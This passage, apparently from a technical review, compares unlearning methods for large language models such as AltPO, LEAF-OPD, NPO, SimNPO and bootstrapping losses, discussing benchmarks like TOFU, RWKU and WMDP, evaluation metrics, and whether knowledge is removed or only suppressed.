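AltPO preserved model utility on TOFU, which covers real authors and general facts as well as invented authors, but it did much more damage when the forget set concerned real people. *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching invented facts with two forms of refusal training and two losses that only suppress the old text. The experiments used RWKU's 200 famous people and two models, Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and a version of Mistral (7 billion).

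They calculated the retain cost by dividing the drop in accuracy on the retain set by the drop on the forget set. If accuracy falls by 0.50 on the forget set and 0.20 on the retain set, the retain cost is 0.40. They also used HaluEval, a general test of hallucination, to see whether training on false answers led to false statements elsewhere. The last column below shows the share of responses without a hallucination.

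| Llama 3 8B | Forget-set accuracy | Retain-set accuracy | Retain cost | No hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.92 | | 0.71 |
| GA | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| NPO | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary training on refusals | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training on invented passages | 0.62 | 0.53 | 1.30 | 0.38 |
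| DPO with invented passages | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| AltPO | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

Of the three methods that teach invented facts, AltPO forgot the most and lost the least retain-set accuracy relative to the amount forgotten, but its ratio was still higher than that of any method in the other two groups. The ratio may be unfair to methods that forget a lot, since the last part of forgetting could do the most damage. On Mistral, GA and AltPO forgot similar amounts, so they can be compared without this problem. GA did better on both measures, with forget-set accuracy of 0.26 and retain-set accuracy of 0.58, against 0.28 and 0.46 for AltPO.

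A missing retain term could explain some of the damage. Ye and colleagues describe AltPO and their other methods without one. RWKU's tests had included a DPO loss with invented answers, and Mekala and colleagues attribute its poor utility to the lack of retain-set training, which the complete AltPO loss includes. Ye and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence of how the methods compare than of how much damage the complete AltPO loss would do.

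### Contradictions among the invented facts

Ye and colleagues offer two explanations for this drawback. The first is that the invented facts contradict each other. Stephen King might be born in Beijing in one passage and in Tokyo in another. Some conflicts are harder to spot, such as invented details about a father and grandfather that can't both be true.

To look for such conflicts, they calculated the training gradient for each passage and measured the cosine of the angle between pairs of gradients. A negative cosine means that training on one passage partly undoes training on the other. Fewer than 10% of pairs of true passages had a negative cosine, compared with nearly half the pairs of invented ones.

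They then built a consistent set of false facts. A language model changed a person's recorded attributes together, so that a new birthplace matched the new country, and wrote 500 passages from the new profile. An automatic check rejected any passage that didn't match the profile. The average cosine rose to 0.69, and negative values almost disappeared.

The effect on unlearning was smaller. Making all the passages consistent lowered forget-set accuracy from 0.49 to 0.38 and left retain-set accuracy at 0.57. The paper's ratio for damage to the retain set fell from about 0.80 to 0.65. But this ratio was 1.30 for the inconsistent passages in the main comparison, so other differences between the two experiments changed it more than removing the conflicts did. AltPO also fits poorly with this explanation, because its five alternatives contradict each other by design, yet it had the lowest ratio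 of the three methods that teach invented facts.

### Inventing facts elsewhere

The other explanation is that a model trained to state falsehoods about one person learns to make things up in general. Ye and colleagues call this hallucination spillover. On Llama 3, all three methods that teach invented facts reduced the share of responses without hallucinations from 0.71 to 0.45 or less. On Mistral, it fell from 0.82 to 0.57 with AltPO and to 0.34 with DPO on invented passages.

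General damage to the model's knowledge could also raise the hallucination rate, but it doesn't explain all the results. GA reduced Mistral's retain-set accuracy by 0.24, but the model's share of responses without hallucinations fell only to 0.77. This supports the view that training on false answers itself raises the hallucination rate.

Refusal training scored high on HaluEval with Llama 3, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the models refused too often, which HaluEval may reward. With Mistral, it lowered the score slightly. To measure hallucination relative to forgetting, Ye and colleagues also divided each method's change in score by the amount forgotten. Two of the ratios reported for Llama do not match that formula, so the scores themselves are more reliable.

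### Copying the model's own behaviour under instructions

AltPO prompts the model for a few replacement answers and trains on them. *LEAF-OPD* (Pang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also prompts the model for a replacement, but trains on the model's full next-token predictions. Its prompt tells the model to refuse, so the method teaches refusals rather than alternative facts.

It uses two copies of the model. The teacher, which stays frozen, receives a forget-set question with an instruction not to answer it. The student receives only the question and writes a reply. At every token, training moves the student's prediction towards the one that the teacher makes for the same partial reply:

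L_forget(θ) = average over the student's replies of KL(student ‖ teacher with the instruction)

The retain term is the same, except that the teacher has no instruction. After training, the student should refuse forget-set questions without being instructed to.

A teacher that refuses when asked a question may still complete a partly written answer correctly, because its instruction has little effect once the answer has begun. Suppose the question is where the invented author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born, and the student has already written that he "was born in". An ordinary teacher lowers the probability of the first word of this reply but may then complete the sentence with the correct city. Pang and colleagues therefore measure how much the instruction lowers the log-probability of each token in the old answer. They require an average drop of more than 1, which corresponds to dividing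 the probability by about 2.7, both over the whole answer and over its second half. If a teacher falls short, they fine-tune it on refusals about other people, using 20 examples for TOFU.

With a weak teacher, the order of the distributions in the KL divergence matters. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, one of which starts a refusal, and the teacher gives that token a probability of 0.99 while the student gives it 0.001. The gradient on that token's logit has a size of 0.99 with the teacher first but only about 0.01 with the student first, because the second gradient is multiplied by the student's small probability. In tests with a weak teacher on Llama 2, forget-set ROUGE was 0.04 with the teacher first and 0.74 with the student first. The order made little difference with a strong teacher.

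The TOFU results show almost no overlap with the old answers, but mostly poor forget quality.

| | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget-set ROUGE | Retain-set ROUGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 1% set | 0.014 | 0.69 | 0.003 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3 8B, 1% set | 0.097 | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.68 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% set | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.67 | 0.007 | 0.95 |
| Llama 2 7B, 10% set | 8.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.68 | 0.007 | 0.94 |

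On the 10% set, forget quality was nearly as low as for a model that has forgotten nothing. The model refused, but its probabilities still seemed to favour the correct answers over the false ones, which is a known weakness of refusal training. The way LEAF-OPD gathers its training text may contribute, because once the student starts refusing, it no longer generates the beginnings of old answers and so stops learning what to do after them.

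LEAF-OPD did better on RWKU with Llama 3. It reduced forget-set overlap from 76.9 to 16.0 and had a retain score of 77.1, compared with an overlap of 24.2 and a retain score of 74.1 for the version of RULE that replays difficult examples. On MUSE news, knowledge of the retain set fell from 55.2 to 32.5. Training Qwen3 took 20 minutes, compared with 5 to 10 minutes for simpler losses. However, LEAF-OPD needs only one reply per question, whereas RULE needs several.

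### What an unlearned model should say

Unlearning methods differ in what counts as a good reply. When the AltPO model outputs that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was an actor, the reply gets full marks for forget utility because it is fluent and answers the question. Under the grading instructions in *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), the same reply would get at most 3 out of 10 for relevance because it isn't a refusal, and it would also lose marks for made-up content.

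Yao and colleagues prefer no answer to a wrong one, because a false statement can mislead the user more easily than a blank reply or obvious nonsense can. They also considered silence easier to learn, since the model only has to recognise which questions to leave unanswered, whereas answering correctly requires knowing the facts. This preference is reasonable for harmful or misleading output, where any fluent continuation might repeat the problem. It is less convincing for a product that people use every day, because a model that leaves some answers blank appears to be broken.

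Maini and colleagues use the retrained model as the standard. Their example is a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and asks for the information to be removed. A model retrained without the article would answer questions about this person as it would about anyone else absent from its training data, and unlearning should produce the same behaviour. This gives researchers a definite target to test against. Maini and colleagues regard a refusal as weak evidence of forgetting.

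Under that standard, invented facts are acceptable if the retrained model would invent them too. Mekala and colleagues take the same view when they measure utility, arguing that a model should reply coherently even about people it has never encountered. But they leave open whether the model should ultimately say "I don't know", and suggest that developers train the behaviour they want after the forgetting stage. People who asked to be forgotten may object to invented facts about them, and Ye and colleagues' results suggest that the model could also make false claims about other people.

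Others want the model to say that it does not know. *Unlearners Can Lie* includes this in its definition of honest unlearning. Such a refusal is readable and lets the user know to look elsewhere, but it is true only if the knowledge has gone. Researchers also need a reliable way to recognise it. The same study's detector counts any reply that starts with "No" as a refusal, so a confident false denial could pass as an admission of ignorance. The researchers checked the detector against GPT-4.1-mini's judgements on 4,000 replies.

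Privacy complicates all these positions, because an unusual reply can reveal what a developer removed. If a model writes fluently about most people but responds to questions about one person with gibberish or a special refusal, someone testing a list of names can guess who asked to be forgotten. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) scores replies partly by looking for refusal phrases, including stock deflections that some unlearned models produce. Plausible made-up answers attract less attention if they resemble the retrained model's answers. AltPO met that condition on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.2, at least by its own test for gibberish.

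The conflict between matching a retrained model and refusing honestly depends partly on how the model answers questions about unfamiliar people. TOFU trains models to answer every question about its fictitious authors, so a model retrained without some of these authors guesses when asked about them, and a refusal stands out. If a model normally says that it doesn't recognise a name, the retrained version would probably do the same. A refusal in the model's usual words would then be honest, match the retrained model and reveal little about what was forgotten. JensUn++ uses refusals of this kind. If a model habitually invents answers about unfamiliar people, no reply meets all these aims, because a refusal singles out the forgotten person and an invented answer spreads false claims about them.

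## How the objectives compare when measured side by side

Papers that introduce an unlearning loss nearly always report that it beats the older ones. Their scores cannot be combined into a ranking because each paper uses its own models, settings and metrics. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 test many losses under the same conditions, but even these disagree about which is best.

### Why scores from separate papers do not line up

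In 2026, two groups unlearned TOFU's 5% forget set from 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models that had learned it to different degrees. Yüce and colleagues started from a version that could recite almost every forget-set answer word for word. Lin, Xu and colleagues, in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, started from one that had much less to forget, as its answers scored only 49.8% for word overlap with the correct ones.

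Tuning can matter as much as the loss. Wang and colleagues found RMU, which disrupts a model's internal representations, weaker than several preference-based losses on TOFU. When Yüce and colleagues tuned every method, RMU got a net score of 85.9 on the 10% set, against 62.8 for SimNPO and 43.0 for NPO. The net score is the drop in correct forget-set answers minus the drop in correct retain-set answers. RMU acts on a few chosen layers, and a poor choice of layer can change its score drastically.

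Researchers also stop training at different points. Zhang and colleagues reported each method's results from the epoch where its forget quality peaked, while Yüce and colleagues always used the model from the end of training. Lin and colleagues trained with NPO for ten passes through the forget set and with the other losses for five.

Papers sometimes use the same metric name for different measurements. In most papers, "forget quality" is TOFU's p-value, so a score of 0.40 is a comfortable pass. Yüce and colleagues use it for the percentage drop in correct forget-set answers, so a score of 40% means the model still gives more than half of those answers.

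### Extraction strength

Extraction strength measures how much of an answer someone has to supply before the model completes the rest. For an answer of T tokens, let k be the smallest number of opening tokens after which the model's most likely continuation is exactly the remainder. Then

extraction strength = 1 − k ÷ T

Suppose the answer has 20 tokens. If the model recites it from the question alone, k is 0 and the score is 1. If the model needs the first five tokens, the score is 0.75. If it can supply only the final full stop, the score is 0.05.

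Unlike the NLL, extraction strength depends on the text the model generates. If unlearning lowers the probability of every token from 0.95 to 0.6, the NLL of the answer rises from 1.0 to 10.2. But each token is still the most likely one, so the model generates the whole answer and extraction strength stays at 1.

Extraction strength requires an exact match, so a model that recites 19 tokens correctly but ends with an exclamation mark instead of a full stop scores zero, the same as a model that writes gibberish. Yüce and colleagues therefore treat a low score as weak evidence of forgetting. In one of their tests, extraction strength on the forget set fell to almost the same level with a method called FUNDIAL (0.047) as with their own ATWU (0.035). But when they reworded the questions and had a judge read the replies, correct answers had dropped by 41% with FUNDIAL and by 84% with ATWU.

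### Testing the metrics themselves

An early version of Dorna and colleagues' OpenUnlearning framework had 9 unlearning methods and 16 metrics. They count 13 methods in the version published at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. They also tested 12 of the metrics, using a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and TOFU's 10% set.

Their first test checks whether a metric can detect knowledge. They trained 30 models on the forget-set facts and 30 without them. To make the task harder, they trained some of the first group on reworded answers or biographies, and some of the second group on false answers or biographies of celebrities. A metric's faithfulness is the chance that it gives a random model from the first group a higher score than a random model from the second. Random scores would give a faithfulness of 0.5.

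Their second test checks whether a metric's score for an unlearned model remains reliable after the model is altered. They compressed the weights of unlearned models to 4 bits, which adds no knowledge and so should not raise the score. They also briefly trained the models on the forget set again, which should raise the score no faster than it does for a retrained model. The robustness score combines the two results.

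| Metric | Faithfulness | Robustness | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Four membership tests | 0.81–0.93 | 0.48–0.57 | 0.61–0.71 |

Exact memorisation is the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly when given the correct preceding tokens. Membership tests use the model's confidence to tell forget-set examples from similar examples it was not trained on.

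The truth ratio was the best at detecting knowledge, which supports TOFU's choice of it, but the test did not cover the p-value that TOFU calculates from it. Extraction strength came first overall because it was more robust. The faithfulness test is easier than real use because its models were either trained on the facts or not, while an unlearned model may retain some knowledge of them.

### The OpenUnlearning ranking

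Dorna and colleagues then compared eight methods on TOFU with the same 1-billion-parameter model and gave each method 27 tuning trials. The forgetting score combines four metrics, including extraction strength and the truth ratio, and is high when little knowledge remains. The privacy score is high when membership tests give similar results for the unlearned model and a retrained one. Utility combines TOFU's model utility with the fluency of replies to forget-set questions. The last two columns give the harmonic mean of these scores, with and without privacy. UNDIAL trains the model to match its own earlier predictions with the logits of the tokens to be forgotten lowered.

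| | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IDK loss | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
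| IdkPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

SimNPO ranked first when all three scores were counted, because it removed about as much as retraining did and lost no utility. GradDiff ranked last, having removed so much more that the forget set was easy to recognise. Without the privacy score, GradDiff ranks first and SimNPO sixth.

The retrained model's 0.47 in the last column follows from its forgetting and utility scores. The paper prints 0.58 in both rankings, but that figure fits only the ranking that includes privacy. Six of the eight methods score higher than the retrained model in the ranking without privacy, so that ranking rewards them for forgetting more than retraining would.

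For the ranking that includes privacy, Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because calculating the privacy score requires a retrained model, which a developer would not have. This selection rule favours strong forgetting, which the final ranking then penalises. A gentler version of NPO might have come closer to the retrained model, but it would not have been selected under this rule. SimNPO may have ranked first partly because none of its trials combined stronger forgetting with high utility. The privacy score, which determines the order, also consists of the four metrics that did worst for robustness.

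Dorna and colleagues do not present the ranking of methods as final, and in slides about the work they call it "highly variable". They note that researchers have not agreed on which metrics to use in tuning and which to keep for the final comparison, and that critics regard the underlying benchmarks as weak measures of progress.

### Multiple choice and free-form answers

Researchers who test forgetting with WMDP often check utility with MMLU. Both benchmarks are multiple choice, so a model can do well on them without writing a sentence. *LLM Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added free-form tests and compared 12 methods on WMDP's biology questions, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Five of the methods, including GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO, lower the likelihood of forget-set text. Four, including RMU, change internal representations. Three, including IdkPO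 and the IDK loss with answer preservation, train refusals or similar replies.

In one example, the models unlearned with NPO and RMU both chose a wrong option, which counts as success on WMDP, but the text they wrote was nonsense. To score free-form answers, the researchers measured whether each reply was factually consistent with the correct answer, and put sample answers in the prompt to help the models use the right format. NPO and RMU had the same multiple-choice accuracy on WMDP but clearly different scores on this test.

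The methods that lower likelihood generally forgot the most on both tests. But a model that can no longer write about biology also scores well on the free-form forgetting test, because nonsense contains no correct facts. Free-form tests of utility showed the damage these methods did. NPO did about as well as RMU on multiple-choice utility tests, but much worse at following instructions and solving mathematical word problems.

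Some refusal methods did better on free-form tests than on multiple choice, where they seemed to forget little, presumably because a model that has learned to write "I don't know" can still pick the right letter. In free-form answers, IdkPO revealed the least of the three, and it followed instructions and solved problems about as well as the original model. The IDK loss with answer preservation reduced utility much more. Yuan and colleagues had found the opposite on questions about real people, so the ranking of these two losses evidently depends on the task.

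Fan and colleagues averaged the multiple-choice and free-form results and judged forgetting and utility together. Methods that change representations ranked first, methods that train refusals second, and methods that lower likelihood last. A developer who cares mainly about stopping hazardous answers could rank them differently, because the methods that lower likelihood produced the most forgetting.

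### Comparisons from 2026

Yüce and colleagues compared losses on two sizes of Llama model. The table shows extraction strength on TOFU's 5% split. A good method scores low on the forget set and close to the original model on the retain set.

| | 1B, forget set | 1B, retain set | 8B, forget set | 8B, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| GradDiff | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
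| NPO | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| SimNPO | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| JensUn | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
| WGA | 0.08 | 0.75 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| ATWU | 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

GradDiff did worse than NPO and SimNPO on both sets with both models. WGA did better than all three.

JensUn ruined the small model and worked well on the large one, but the settings also differed, so this doesn't show that JensUn needs a large model. Yüce and colleagues tuned most settings on the small model with the 10% set, where JensUn kept a retain-set score of 0.57. They then lowered the learning rate by a third for the large model. The size of the forget set mattered too. On the 1% set, the large model still scored 0.89 on the forget set after JensUn, so it had forgotten very little. Ten passes through 40 questions allow only about 20 updates.

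The large model's replies to general requests also got worse, which the table does not show. After the model unlearned the 5% set with JensUn, its replies had a win rate of 29% against the original model's, where 50% means equal quality. After it unlearned the 10% set, the win rate was 11%.

The ranking of NPO and SimNPO reversed between the small and large models. On the 10% set, NPO had a net score of 54.6 and SimNPO 33.9 with the small model, but with the large model NPO had 43.0 and SimNPO 62.8. Each score comes from a single run, so chance may explain part of the reversal.

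Lin and colleagues also used the 5% set, with 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 models. Their metric, F1, is twice the number of words two answers share, divided by the total number of words in both. Their "GD" is gradient difference (GradDiff) with equal weights on its two terms.

| F1 (%) | Llama, forget set | Qwen, forget set | Llama, retain set | Qwen, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
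| Original model | 49.8 | 43.6 | 50.2 | 43.4 |
| GradDiff | 43.5 | 20.9 | 48.7 | 32.0 |
| GA with KL term | 47.9 | 16.8 | 50.4 | 19.1 |
| NPO | 27.0 | 21.9 | 34.4 | 24.7 |

On Llama, NPO cut F1 by 22.9 points on the forget set and 15.8 on the retain set, while GradDiff cut it by 6.3 and 1.5. This comparison is uneven because the NPO loss in this study has no retain term and NPO trained for twice as many passes. The Qwen comparison is fairer because the two methods reached nearly the same forget-set F1. GradDiff kept 7.3 points more on the retain set, although this may mostly show the benefit of a retain term. The results include no retrained model, so they don't show whether any method removed too much.

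The study is mainly about agents, which can look up information as well as answer from their weights. When Lin and colleagues gave the Qwen models a memory store and a search tool, the model unlearned with the KL term went from the lowest forget-set F1 of the three to the highest, at 36.9%.

### Some facts are harder to unlearn

How much a model forgets can depend on the type of fact. Lin and colleagues found that NPO on Qwen lowered F1 from 51.0% to 1.7% on questions about authors' names, but only from 46.1% to 31.0% on questions about their parents and families. These groups contain just 10 and 20 questions, and the pattern was different for other losses.

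There is stronger evidence that how often a fact appeared in training affects unlearning. TOFU can't show this effect because its models are trained equally on every invented author. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group appearing ten times as often as the rest. They then made the models unlearn answers to questions about either the frequent or the rare biographies, and tested them both with questions and with sentences from the biographies to complete.

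With gradient ascent on the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both the frequent and the rare biographies, but the model could still complete about 20 percentage points more of the frequent ones. The same pattern appeared with SimNPO and with larger models. After refusal training, the smallest model still completed at least 98% of the biographies in both groups, so this loss had changed little besides the model's answers to questions.

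Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo-7B, a model with public training data. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, appeared close together in that data. The typical count for common facts was at least 100 times that for rare ones. For a similar loss of utility, unlearning removed rare facts more thoroughly than common ones. Even when the model stopped writing the answers to common facts, it still gave those answers a probability of at least 99% in a true-or-false test.

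Common facts in real text may also differ from rare ones in ways other than frequency. A famous capital, for example, appears in many related facts that could help the model infer it. The GPT-2 experiment avoids this problem because its groups differed only in the number of repetitions. A loss that works well on TOFU may therefore do worse on a well-known person than on a private individual.

### Comparing whole trade-off curves

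Most of the tables above give one result per method, but the same loss can produce many different models. Training longer or with a higher learning rate usually makes the model forget more of the forget set and does more damage elsewhere. Plotting forgetting against retention for these models gives the method's trade-off curve.

Tuning runs by Yüce and colleagues show why the curve matters. The researchers trained a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model to forget ten famous people from RWKU, trying five learning rates for each loss. The table gives the best three rates for GradDiff and WGA, with word overlap on questions about the forgotten people and on related questions the model should still answer.

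| | Learning rate (millionths) | Forget-set overlap (lower is better) | Related-question overlap (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 1.18 | 0.053 | 0.445 |
| GradDiff | 1.90 | 0.045 | 0.399 |
| GradDiff | 2.70 | 0.033 | 0.346 |
| WGA | 1.54 | 0.061 | 0.515 |
| WGA | 1.57 | 0.063 | 0.502 |
| WGA | 3.00 | 0.034 | 0.427 |

If a paper reported only the first GradDiff row and the last WGA row, neither method would be clearly better. WGA would show more forgetting (0.034 against 0.053), but GradDiff would show better retention (0.445 against 0.427). Someone who cared mostly about retention might choose GradDiff.

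WGA had the better trade-off between forgetting and retention across the range that both losses covered. At the highest learning rates, forgetting was almost equal, but retention was 0.427 with WGA and 0.346 with GradDiff. At the lowest rates, WGA was 0.008 worse on forgetting and 0.070 better on retention. The two WGA runs with nearly identical learning rates differ by 0.013 on related questions, which gives a rough idea of how large a difference must be to be meaningful.

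The same reasoning applies to the Llama results from Lin and colleagues. NPO lowered forget-set F1 by 22.9 points and GradDiff lowered it by 6.3, so the two results are at very different levels of forgetting. To compare the losses, someone would have to train GradDiff until its forget-set F1 had also fallen by about 23 points, then measure its retain-set F1. If retraining without the forget set is feasible, the retrained model should be on the same graph, because a privacy request does not call for forgetting far beyond that model's level.

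## Whether the knowledge is gone or only less likely to be said

The tests in the last section mostly score what a model writes or the probability it assigns to an answer. A model can do well on both and still store the fact in its weights. Ren and colleagues therefore distinguish removal, which eliminates the knowledge, from suppression, which leaves it in place but stops the model from expressing it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) adds a level in between, where the model's representation of the fact is weaker but not gone. It classifies most gradient-based methods as suppression, the lowest level.

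Whether a developer needs removal or suppression depends on the purpose. A deletion request under data-protection law may require removal, because it concerns the data as well as the output. A developer who wants a chatbot to stop giving harmful answers may need only suppression. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent (GA) and NPO as attempts at removal, and refusals and invented answers as suppression, but they doubt that GA and NPO actually remove the knowledge.

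Ren and colleagues' main evidence comes from the model's internal representations of three kinds of TOFU-style questions: forget-set questions, retain-set questions and questions the model had never seen. All three had similar representations before unlearning. Afterwards, the retain-set and never-seen questions were still close together, but the forget-set questions had moved far away from both. If the model had lost the facts, forget-set questions should look like never-seen ones, so they conclude that forget-set questions instead act as a signal to answer badly. The model also did worse on an ordinary question when the prompt combined it with a forget-set question.

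### One wording at a time

Most of the forget terms in this report lower the probability of particular sentences, but many sentences can state the same fact. Suppose a model answers a question with the wording from its training data 90% of the time, with a paraphrase 6% of the time and with something unrelated 4% of the time. Unlearning cuts the probability of the original wording to 0.1%, and the other two probabilities grow in proportion. The NLL of the forget-set answer rises from 0.1 to 6.9, which looks like thorough forgetting. But the paraphrase now has a probability of 60%, so the model still states the fact in most of its replies. The squeezing effect could raise that figure further, since it favours whatever was already likely.

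Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, found replies like this after using NPO to unlearn TOFU's 10% set from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. When asked about Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the original model answered that she typically writes in English to reach a global audience. After unlearning, the model answered, "She mainly writes in English." The probability of the old answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06 and its ROUGE score from 1.00 to 0.20, so both metrics suggested that the unlearning had worked.

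A retrained model might also guess English, so this example proves little by itself. When asked for a book with the same theme as "The Town That Drowned", the unlearned model gave the correct title, "The Village That Vanished", in a new sentence, which is harder to explain as a guess. Some of the paper's other examples are weaker because the question already contains the fact the model supposedly leaked, such as an author's birthplace.

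Li and colleagues also looked for the pattern across many replies. They generated a varied set from the original model, sorted them by probability, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how close each was in meaning to the old answer. The most probable fifth were the closest. The NPO model's replies scored only slightly below that group and well above the retrained model's. Early in training, both GA and NPO made the original model's most probable replies more likely. GA later made these improbable too, but under NPO they stayed probable.

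The ratings should be read with some caution because the judge's instructions contradict themselves. They define a score of 5 as identical meaning but also count it as a success, although successful unlearning should change the meaning. The probability measurements avoid this problem, but they don't show whether the likely replies contain the old fact.

### Penalising what the model now finds likely

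As a remedy, Li and colleagues penalise the model's own likely predictions, which they call its beliefs, along with the old answer. Their approach, bootstrapping (BS), has one version for tokens and one for whole replies.

The token version, BS-T, replaces the single unwanted token at each position with a mixture:

t = (1 − b) · e + b · q

Here e puts all its probability on the unwanted token, and q is the model's current prediction, restricted to its k most likely tokens and rescaled to add up to 1. The weight b sets how much the likely tokens count. The loss is

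L_BS-T(θ) = average over forget-set answers of Σ t(v) · ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v at every position, and training treats q as fixed during each step. With b = 0, this is GA.

The other version, BS-S, samples several complete replies to each forget-set question and adds them to the forget set:

L_BS-S(θ) = (1 − b) · L(forget-set answers) + b · L(sampled replies)

In the example above, about 60% of the sampled replies would be the paraphrase, so training would lower its probability directly.

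The token version does much less than its description suggests. One step with learning rate η changes the logit of each token by η(p − t). With b = 0.2, k = 2 and η = 1, the changes in the almost-forgotten example from the section on gradient ascent are:

| | GA | BS-T |
|---|---|---|
| Historical (unwanted) | −0.99 | −0.79 |
| Romance | +0.79 | +0.63 |
| Fantasy | +0.20 | +0.16 |

BS-T still raises the logit of "Romance", the most likely alternative. Every change is about 20% smaller than under GA, and this holds whenever the k most likely tokens have nearly all the probability. The step is therefore close to a GradDiff step with a slightly smaller forget weight. A likely alternative's logit falls only if those k tokens have a total probability below b. One of the paper's theorems gives the belief term the opposite sign, but its proof agrees with the calculation here.

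The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on TOFU. The score is the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a utility score.

| | 10% set | 5% set | 1% set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| NPO | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| BS-T | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| BS-S | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Retrained model | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

BS-S came first among the unlearning methods on all three sets, but its lead over NPO on the 10% set was only 0.01. Tuning may explain part of the gap between BS-T and GradDiff, since Li and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings for BS-T and seven for GradDiff. When they added sampled replies to three older losses on the 10% set, the score rose by 0.02 with GA and with weighted gradient ascent, and stayed the same with NPO.

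The gain was larger on WMDP with the Zephyr model. BS-S reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 26%, about the level of guessing, and kept MMLU accuracy at 54%. NPO reached 27% on biology but only 44% on MMLU. RMU did slightly better than BS-S on MMLU, with 55%.

BS-S penalises sampled replies whether or not they contain the forgotten fact, so it also penalises harmless guesses and honest admissions of ignorance, a drawback that these scores hardly reflect. This may be why some replies were garbled. The answer about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's language, for example, avoided the word "English" but ended in a string of hyphenated fragments. Results also depended heavily on b, which Li and colleagues expect developers to tune for each model and dataset.

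### The margin cliff

Even for a single wording, a low probability does not show how close the model is to giving the old answer. *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, published in July 2026, uses the answer margin instead:

m = ln p(correct token) − ln p(strongest rival)

The margin is positive if the model gives the correct token the highest probability. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01. The NLL is then 4.6, however the rest of the probability is distributed. If one other token has the remaining 0.99, the margin is −4.6, and the model is confidently wrong. If 99 other tokens have 0.01 each, the margin is 0, and the correct token is tied for most likely.

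The study applied 14 unlearning methods to Llama 3 models of three sizes, using TOFU's 10% set. It measured each answer's margin at the position where the model was most uncertain. In 41 of the 42 combinations of method and model size, the average margin stayed above the retrained model's. The paper calls this barrier the margin cliff. The table gives some of the results.

| Average margin | 1B | 3B | 8B |
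|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | −4.01 | −4.17 | −4.93 |
| NPO | −2.03 | −1.64 | −2.36 |
| SimNPO | −0.59 | −0.33 | +0.50 |
| JensUn | −0.56 | −0.10 | +0.28 |
| GradDiff | −2.33 | −1.55 | −5.42 |

A margin of −4.01 means that the most likely alternative token is about 55 times as likely as the correct one. At −2.03 it is about 8 times as likely, and at −0.59 less than twice as likely. In the one exception, GradDiff on the largest model, the margin fell below the retrained model's only because the unlearned model had collapsed.

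This result and the earlier finding that these losses often push the old answer's NLL too high can both be true, because the NLL adds up every token while the margin here covers one position per answer. On the smallest model, the lowest token probabilities had fallen to between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹³, while the average probability of a correct token was still between 0.29 and 0.83. Unlearning had suppressed some tokens far too much and others too little. The choice of position also matters, because the most uncertain token may not be the one that states the fact, and it can differ between models.

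### Why the margin stops falling

For saturating losses such as NPO and JensUn, the proposed cause is a balance between the forget and retain terms. As a token becomes unlikely, the forget term pushes its probability down less and less, while the retain term keeps pushing it up because retained answers use many of the same words. In TOFU, about 44% of the distinct word pairs in the 10% forget set also occur in the retain set.

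As a rough illustration, suppose the forget term pushes a token's logit down with a strength of 2√p, where p is the token's probability, and the retain term indirectly pushes it up with a strength of 0.2. The two cancel at p = 0.01, so once training settles there, further training doesn't lower p. To reach p = 0.0001, the retain term's push would have to be ten times weaker.

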